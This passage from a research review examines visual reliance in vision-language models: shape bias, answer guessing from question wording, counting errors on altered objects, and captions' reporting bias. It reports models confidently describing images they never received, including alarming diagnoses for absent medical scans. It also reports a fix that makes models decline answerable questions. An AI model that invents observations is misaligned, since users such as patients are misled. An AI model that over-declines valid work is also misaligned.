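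The training data still strongly influences which images a model gets wrong. On sketches, two differently designed networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, had an error consistency of 0.74 with each other. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on a restyled version of ImageNet had an error consistency of only 0.44. On edge drawings, the figures were 0.68 and 0.10. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts. If so, some of CLIP's distinctive errors may come from the different images it was trained on rather than from the captions.

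*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared shape bias in models with matching or similar architectures, including ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

| Architecture | Training | Base (%) | Large (%) | Huge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | class labels | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| ConvNeXt | captions (CLIP) | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| Vision transformer | class labels | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
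| Vision transformer | captions (CLIP) | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |

CLIP-trained models have a higher shape bias in every column, but the difference ranges from 1 point for the largest transformers to 26 points for the largest ConvNeXts. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of about 21% for OpenAI's older CLIP ResNet-50, slightly below the 22% for the same design trained on ImageNet. OpenAI's ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 learned from the same kind of captions, but their shape biases differ by about 40 points.

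Even the advantage for the Base transformer is uncertain. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of labelled images, and measured 45.4%, only one point below the CLIP model of the same size in the table. The supervised Base transformer in the table had also trained on ImageNet-21k, but with a different training procedure, so details of the procedure may matter about as much as captions do.

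Larger models in the table have a higher shape bias, but the Large and Huge CLIP models were also trained on five times as much data as the Base ones. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared two sizes of CLIP trained on the same 80 million image-text pairs. The ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 54%, 9 points below the smaller ViT-B/32. But Vishniakov and colleagues cite a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that reached 87%, even though it was trained on class labels rather than captions.

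A preference for shape develops during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of one OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from the start of training to epoch 65. The model relied heavily on texture in the early epochs and less later, and it also became less sensitive to noise.

By another measure, however, the same model became less like people. The researchers compared CLIP's similarity scores for pairs of original and distorted pictures with people's ratings of image quality. The agreement peaked early in training and then declined. The researchers suggest that all these trends have one cause, a shift in the model from fine visual detail to more abstract features. That is plausible, but many properties of a model change steadily during training, so their curves will correlate even if the causes are different.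 The study also followed only one model.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

Further training on ImageNet can remove much of CLIP's preference for shape. Gavrikov and colleagues found a shape bias of 59.8% for the 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14 in zero-shot classification and 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fine-tuned model's shape bias is closer to that of the ImageNet ResNet-50 than to that of the original CLIP.

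Tu and colleagues tested whether the images or the training method caused such a loss. They fine-tuned two CLIP models on ImageNet, once as ordinary classifiers and once with a contrastive objective that kept matching images to text.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned as a classifier (%) | Fine-tuned with contrastive loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 57.5 | 40.1 | 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

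The pictures were the same, so the classifier training must account for most of the loss. Two methods that adapt the prompts or add a small module, instead of retraining the whole encoder, also left shape bias almost unchanged. Tu and colleagues infer that matching images with text sustains the preference for shape. This is the best evidence that language itself plays a part, although contrastive fine-tuning may also preserve the preference simply because it alters the encoder less.

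Image resolution also affects texture bias. In all seven pairs of fine-tuned models that Tu and colleagues compared, the one fine-tuned on larger images was more texture-biased. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION data, shape bias was 45% with 224-pixel images and 33% with 384-pixel images. Higher resolution makes fine surface detail easier to see. The larger images also slightly improved ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so a developer who chooses the most accurate version may end up with the one that relies more on texture.

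### What the language model adds

In a chat model, the language model could preserve or change the encoder's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 chat models with their own encoders, which they tested with zero-shot classification. The chat model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below its encoder's to 7.4 points above. The difference was statistically significant in only four cases, two in each direction. So the language model changes shape bias somewhat, but it does not consistently make vision more human-like.

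The size of the language model made little difference. LLaVA-NeXT scored 59% with 7 billion parameters, 57% with 13 billion and 56% with 34 billion. Training LLaVA-1.5's language model along with the connecting layer also hardly changed the shape bias of its image descriptions, which was 61.8% before and 61.4% after.

However, the chat models sometimes answer differently from their encoders. Error consistency between a chat model and its encoder ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, so even models with a similar shape bias differed on individual images. Gavrikov and colleagues infer that the encoder passes on information about both shape and texture, and that the language model then selects one of them. The three models whose probabilities they examined assigned nearly all the probability to a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of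 cases.

If both cues reach the language model, the user's question might change which one it uses. The researchers replaced their neutral question with an instruction to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture". They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, given the accuracy and shape bias that each earlier prompt had produced. Depending on the prompt, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, without much change in accuracy.

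The neutral question had given a shape bias of 68%, so prompts could raise it by only about 4 points but could lower it by 19. The search also used the test images, so the prompts might work less well on other images. Changing the image had a much larger effect. Adding noise, which hides texture, raised the model's shape bias to 91.7%, and shuffling small patches, which destroys the outline, lowered it to 6.1%. People also find it hard to switch cues on request. In the original study, participants told to ignore the shape and name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

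### Does the test measure what it should?

Recent critics argue that the cue-conflict images favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer fills the background as well as the object with the new texture, so there is more texture than shape to detect. The transferred texture can also contain colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons for each category, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

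*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Removing the texture outside the object raised models' shape-bias scores, although the object's shape did not change. A model can thus score higher without getting better at recognising shapes.

Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of removing one kind of information at a time, instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, or smoothed the surfaces to suppress texture. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts mainly the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as ears or wheels. The table shows how much of their original accuracy twenty people and several models retained.

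| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle (%) | 6-by-6 shuffle (%) | Texture smoothed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| DeiT, a supervised vision transformer | 94 | 73 | 93 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture, so "texture bias" may be the wrong description of its weakness. CLIP was closest to people in all three columns, but the supervised DeiT was only 2 to 3 points behind. Better training methods also closed most of the gap for the ResNet-50 without any captions. However, shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some models may have been trained on similarly altered images.

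Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias formula as well as the images. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that does so in 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. With a restricted list, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 20% accuracy for shape and 30% for texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. When the models could use all their labels, the averages were 4% and 21%, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%.

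Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label among all the model's labels, so second place scores 0.5. Separate averages over the shape images and the texture images measure the model's sensitivity to each cue.

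On this test, three OpenCLIP transformers all preferred shape, but so did three versions of the image-only encoder DINOv2, which shows that captions are not necessary for the preference. The new test has its own weakness. It measures how well a model recognises each cue but never puts the two in competition, so a model could score higher on shape because the shape classes are easier than the texture classes.

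### Shape bias and other shortcuts

A model with a higher shape bias may still rely on other kinds of shortcuts just as much. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet models on ImageNet photographs that people had annotated for properties such as an unusual texture or background. After adjusting for overall accuracy, as in effective robustness, CLIP did better than the other models on unusual shapes and textures, no better on unusual backgrounds, and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects.

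Written words are an even clearer exception. On the SCAM photographs, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the handwritten word more often than the object, despite its shape bias. This bias gives no obvious protection, since letters are also shapes.

Contrastive training preserved CLIP's shape bias when Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet. But in the earlier experiment with coloured backgrounds, it made CLIP rely on colour almost as strongly as classifier training did. That experiment did not measure shape bias, so it is unclear whether CLIP still preferred shape after learning to rely on colour.

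Models can also gain shape bias while becoming less robust. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training gave a ResNet-50 a higher shape bias but made it more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. On REFINED-BIAS, adversarial training did not significantly change the preference for shape, so part of the apparent gain may come from the cue-conflict test itself.

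Reducing numerical precision has a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues stored the numbers in ImageNet-trained ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks' cue-conflict shape bias rose while their ImageNet accuracy fell. REFINED-BIAS showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both shape and texture.

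## Do multimodal chat models look at the image before they answer?

Chat models usually use the image, but often only to recognise what it shows, and then tend to give the answer that is normally true of such an object. When pictures showed familiar things with an unusual number of parts, 16 models counted the parts correctly about half the time on average, while the majority answer of a group of people was right 97.5% of the time. Models also answer many benchmark questions correctly without any image and often describe images they were never given, but neither result shows that a model ignores an image it has received.

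### Guessing from the question

In *visual question answering*, a model gets a picture and a question about it. The first version of the widely used VQA dataset has 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs, and many of the answers are easy to guess without seeing the picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy.

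A *language prior* is a model's tendency to favor certain answers based on the question alone. To measure its strength, Goyal and colleagues trained a model that received only the questions. It scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also received the images.

They then built VQA v2, in which most questions come with two similar pictures that have different answers. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to choose one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. For example, few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow. On the new dataset, the competition winner scored 54.2% after training on the old data and 59.1% after training on the new data. The question-only model still scored 43.0%, although it has to give the same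 answer for both pictures in a pair.

VQA v2 left the common answers similar in training and testing, so a model could still score better by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by creating VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), which puts all questions with the same opening words and the same answer into either the training set or the test set. For example, "white" might be a frequent answer to "What color is the" in training, and "black" in testing. The competition winner's accuracy fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3% on the rearranged version, and the question-only model's fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

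The drop in accuracy on VQA-CP does not measure how often models ignore the image. Answers that were common in training are almost never right in the test set, so a model also loses accuracy if it falls back on them only when the image is unclear.

### Describing images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what recent chat models do when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings, and sent them to the models without the images. They used GPT-5 to label a response a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average.

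Multimodal chat models sometimes describe images they were never given. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro was also asked to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, more often than normal findings. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore still receive an alarming diagnosis.

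How often models answer as if they had seen a missing image depends on the prompt. Telling them to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. In the companies' own chat apps, the models noticed the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this difference. The requests for diagnoses contained a similar line telling the model that an image was attached.

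### How much accuracy remains without images?

Asadi and colleagues also ran six benchmarks with and without their images or videos. Their *mirage score* is the share of accuracy that a model keeps:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the four models tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

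The score gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then $s+(1-s)/k$. Solving for $s$ with and without images, and dividing one by the other, gives a corrected score:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without images}-1/k}{\text{accuracy with images}-1/k}$$

On four-option questions, a model that scores 75% with images and 50% without them has a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the mirage score to 25/50, or 50%. Guessing inflates the score more on yes/no questions, such as the 430 that Asadi and colleagues used from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark. A model that scores 80% on such questions with images would have a mirage score of about 63% if it guessed at random without them.

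Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to correct nine of their results. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects and has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and both have five options per question.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
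| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

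The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. It assumes that the models always chose an option, as their prompts required. If Gemini 3 Pro sometimes declined anyway, the correction subtracts too much.

Asadi and colleagues state that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added. In the table, this is untrue of Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA even before the correction, and after the correction it is true of only five of the nine results. Still, all three models beat chance by 12 to 29 points without images.

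The researchers also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had practised on questions written in the same way. Its success shows how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers, as did the question-only model's score on the first VQA dataset.

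In another test, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image uses patterns that it does not use when guessing openly. That is possible, but the new prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever caused the lower scores, researchers who use "guess" prompts to find questions that need no image will probably miss some of them.

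### Does a model ignore an image it has?

These experiments are strong evidence that many benchmark questions can be answered from their text, and good evidence that models invent images, at least when a prompt implies that there is one. They don't show that models ignore the images they are given. A person could answer many of the same questions without the picture but would still look at it if it were there. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

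The cleaned-up benchmarks suggest that models often do use the image. The researchers removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the models scored 67% to 73% with the images, so the images must have helped. On MicroVQA they scored only 15% to 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The images may have helped little there, but the scores could also be low because this kind of filter keeps the hardest questions and any with a wrong answer in the key.

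The filter also removes valid questions. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions. The removal of 75% of MMMU-Pro therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of its questions are flawed.

A more direct test of whether a model uses the image is to show it a picture that contradicts what it expects.

### Familiar objects with something changed

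Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures and some specially made patterns, their accuracy averaged 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.1%.

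Some of these tasks are hard for people too. Participants with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps most counts small. It has 554 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four.

The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures somewhat overstate how well one person would do, because they are based on the majority answer of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual number, so the errors were not random miscounts.

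Newer models have the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the 16 on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B did best on the altered pictures, at 64.6%, ahead of both closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning turned off. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average, but they did not report this comparison for the closed models.

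Missing parts are especially easy to overlook. Models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested only removals, such as an aeroplane without engines, and asked whether the missing part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered "not visible" for 75.4% of the pictures, GPT-5.2 for 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 44.1%. Claude's most common mistake was to call the part visible but hard to see, a more cautious error than calling it clearly visible.

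Guo and colleagues then told the models that an object detector had not found the part. This helped most models only modestly; GPT-5.2, for example, rose to 64.4%. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did not help. The test has only 118 pictures, so small differences between models mean little.

### Recognising instead of counting

The question alone does not seem to cause these errors, although they resemble the effects of a language prior. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed. The model must therefore have recognised the parrot in the picture, then given the number of parts that parrots normally have. The spurious cue here is the identity of the object, whereas many of the cues in SpuriVerse are other things that tend to appear with the object.

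Making the subject harder to recognise should then raise accuracy, and it does. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, and average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%. For flags, boards and patterns, however, they sometimes changed the rest of the picture substantially, so removing ordinary backgrounds does not explain the whole gain. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that flipping the pictures and wording the questions in an unfamiliar way raised accuracy on several of Vo and colleagues' counting tasks for all 14 models tested.

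Adding a warning to the prompt that some images were digitally altered, and telling the model to count only what it saw, raised average accuracy slightly, from 49.5% to 53.8%.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. Cropped or enlarged views of the relevant part improved the results of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made their results worse. The prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, so the results partly measure how susceptible a model is to suggestion.

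### What happens inside the model?

Vo and colleagues found evidence that vision encoders keep the unusual detail even when a model gives the usual answer. Linear probes trained on the encoders' output reached 95.3% accuracy on the leg-counting task. An image editor had added the extra legs, so the probes might have detected traces of the editing instead of counting. But Alzahrani and colleagues also found that models' attention to the relevant parts of the image was weaker when they gave the usual number, and that strengthening this attention reduced the error. The information therefore seems to reach the language model at least in part but to have too little influence on the answer.

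In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that a model is not relying on an image it was given. An answer alone does not show whether the model used the image, so they asked each question with and without it. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not answer. They also reworded each question and paired versions that received different labels, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

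After training on these pairs, linear probes on Qwen3-VL-32B's internal vectors distinguished the two kinds of response with 72% accuracy on VQA-RAD. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, their accuracy was 57% to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A simple classifier that used only the words of the responses scored between 45% and 59%.

Probes that received the difference between the internal vectors with and without the image did much better, with up to 96% accuracy for the same model. This is less impressive than it sounds because the labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and these probes had information about both. The labels are also imperfect, since a model that guesses correctly without the image may give the same answer when it uses the image.

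Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes: a model may answer directly from the text, or it may represent visual content that isn't there. To tell these apart, they measured how much a question increases the log-probability of its correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For the small model Ovis2.5-2B, the average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD. The wording of the radiology questions did not help the model, yet it still produced mirages on them, so it may have relied on imagined visual content. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the model's internal vectors would change its answers.

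Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, did intervene. They argue that training makes the image vectors too similar to text vectors, so that patterns common in captions obscure visual detail. They collected vectors for many captions and found the directions $k_1, k_2, \ldots$ along which these vary most. They then removed the first $n$ directions from each image vector $v$:

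$$v-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Here $m$ is the average of the caption vectors. The operation resembles removing a spurious direction from CLIP's embeddings, but it doesn't require naming a cue, because the directions come from captions in general.

The method reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, though LLaVA also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. The method worked well on objects that often appear together. In pictures with a dining table but no people, cups or bottles, it reduced false mentions of those missing objects by more than half on average. Accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is present rose by only about one point for both models. The tests did not include altered objects, so it is unclear whether the method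 would help a model count the legs on a five-legged dog.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is $H(A\mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer when both are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is $H(A\mid Q)$. The cost of ignoring the image is the difference:

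$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

This quantity, the *conditional mutual information*, is what the image adds to the question.

Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 5% are green, and the picture always shows the colour clearly. A model that uses the picture can reduce its loss to 0. A model that ignores it does best by giving "yellow" a probability of 95%, for an average loss of 0.20. If the two colours were equally common, the lowest average loss without the picture would be 0.69. Training therefore only weakly favours using the picture when the answer is predictable without it.

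A model that ignores the image still loses some accuracy, so the argument explains why the pressure to look can be weak, but not why a particular model ignores the image. The loss also varies by subject. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images improved the accuracy of commercial models by 1 to 77 points.

A second gap in training could explain the invented images. The training data contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so the model never learns the right response to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it then answers as if it had the kind of image that usually comes with the question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, this would also explain the excess of alarming diagnoses.

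### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a remedy called TIDE, which has two stages. The first trains the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than other images. The second trains the language model on four versions of every example. The model should answer when given the correct image, and say that it cannot answer when given a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) or an image from a different domain.

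The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds. When given a blank or wrong image, the models answered as if it were suitable in 45% to 88% of cases before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. An automated judge classified the responses, and a check against human labels showed that it counts too many as mirages.

The next table shows how much the choice of examples in the second stage matters, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the first stage.

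| Training examples | Mirages with blank or wrong images (%) | Valid questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Correct images and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| All four kinds | 6.1 | 22.2 |
| Correct images and unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 0.4 |

Training on questions paired with their correct images made the problem much worse, as expected from the argument about gaps in the training data. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions did not solve it; the training data had to include unsuitable images.

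The theory behind the first stage has less support. Ahmed and colleagues prove that adding a certain contrastive loss rules out a model that ignores the image. When they trained a model with that loss, mirages stayed near their original level. TIDE therefore uses a different loss, which the proof does not cover. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first stage alone raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

TIDE also makes models refuse questions they could answer. The share of valid questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined rose from 2.6% to 14.8%, averaged over four training runs. In one run of InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. Wrong images from the same domain remained the hardest to detect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 24.4% of them, compared with 0.4% of blank images.

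Recognising an unsuitable image is also a different skill from reading a suitable one carefully. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, accuracy was 56.2% before TIDE and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error.

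## What do web captions fail to teach?

People rarely write down what is obvious, so web captions seldom say how things are arranged, how many there are or what is absent. CLIP models score little better than chance on tests of spatial relations, and worse than chance on some tests of negation. The captions are one cause, and the other is the contrastive loss, which a model can keep low by recognising the things in a picture without learning how they relate.

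### What people leave out

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things occur and how often people mention them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. Phrases such as "her eyes" occurred 18.5 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" only 47,000 times. A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would conclude that murder is more common than breathing and that few people have a spleen.

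Gordon and Van Durme explain the gap partly with the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who described maxims that people tacitly follow in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry lists four categories of maxims: quantity, quality, relation and manner. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the situation requires, but no more. People expect pencils to be yellow, so they mention a pencil's color when it is blue but not when it is yellow.

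Captions can leave out visible properties such as colour. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which people described a Vespa scooter as yellow but did not mention the colour of yellow bananas. Captions also leave out whole objects. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) found that, in a set of 500 densely annotated photographs, a caption mentioned on average 2.7 of about 8 main objects.

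### Four kinds of reasoning

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined four kinds of information that Grice's maxims lead people to omit: spatial relations, counts, negation and temporal order. Someone who photographs a cup to the left of a plate will probably write "a cup and a plate". "Left of" adds a detail that nobody asked for, and it could mean the viewer's left or the left of something in the picture. Writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six cats, and people have no reason to mention that there are no parrots.

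The researchers left out cases like the yellow banana because models handle them well. Yellow looks much the same on a banana and a scooter, so a model can learn the colour from other captions. "Before" is harder to learn this way, because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

They searched training texts for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then checked samples by hand, because a caption such as "jeans under $25" contains a spatial word but no spatial relation. The table shows the estimated percentage of texts that really contain each kind of information. Paid annotators wrote the COCO captions, and Molmo is a chat model with public training data.

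| Training text | Spatial (%) | Counting (%) | Negation (%) | Temporal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The estimates are rough because the keyword lists were short and each hand-checked sample had only 100 texts.

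Kamath and colleagues then tested models on multiple-choice questions about each skill. The spatial test has 412 pictures of two household objects, with captions that differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of". For counting, the model chooses a number from 2 to 10. For negation, it chooses the one true caption from four of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". In the temporal test, it decides whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.

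| Model | Spatial (%) | Counting (%) | Negation (%) | Temporal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
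| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP's results roughly follow how often each skill appears in LAION's captions. Counting is the most common skill and the one CLIP does best, but the counting pictures came from LAION, so the OpenCLIP models may have seen them in training.

CLIP scores below chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions for each image negate an attribute the object has, such as "not red" for a red cup, while the correct caption negates one it lacks. A model that recognised every attribute but ignored "not" would rank the three wrong captions above the correct one and score zero.

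### Do more data, larger models or more languages help?

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs. More computing power clearly lowered the error rate on ImageNet but not on the spatial or temporal tests. It helped with counting, though extrapolating the trend suggests matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%.

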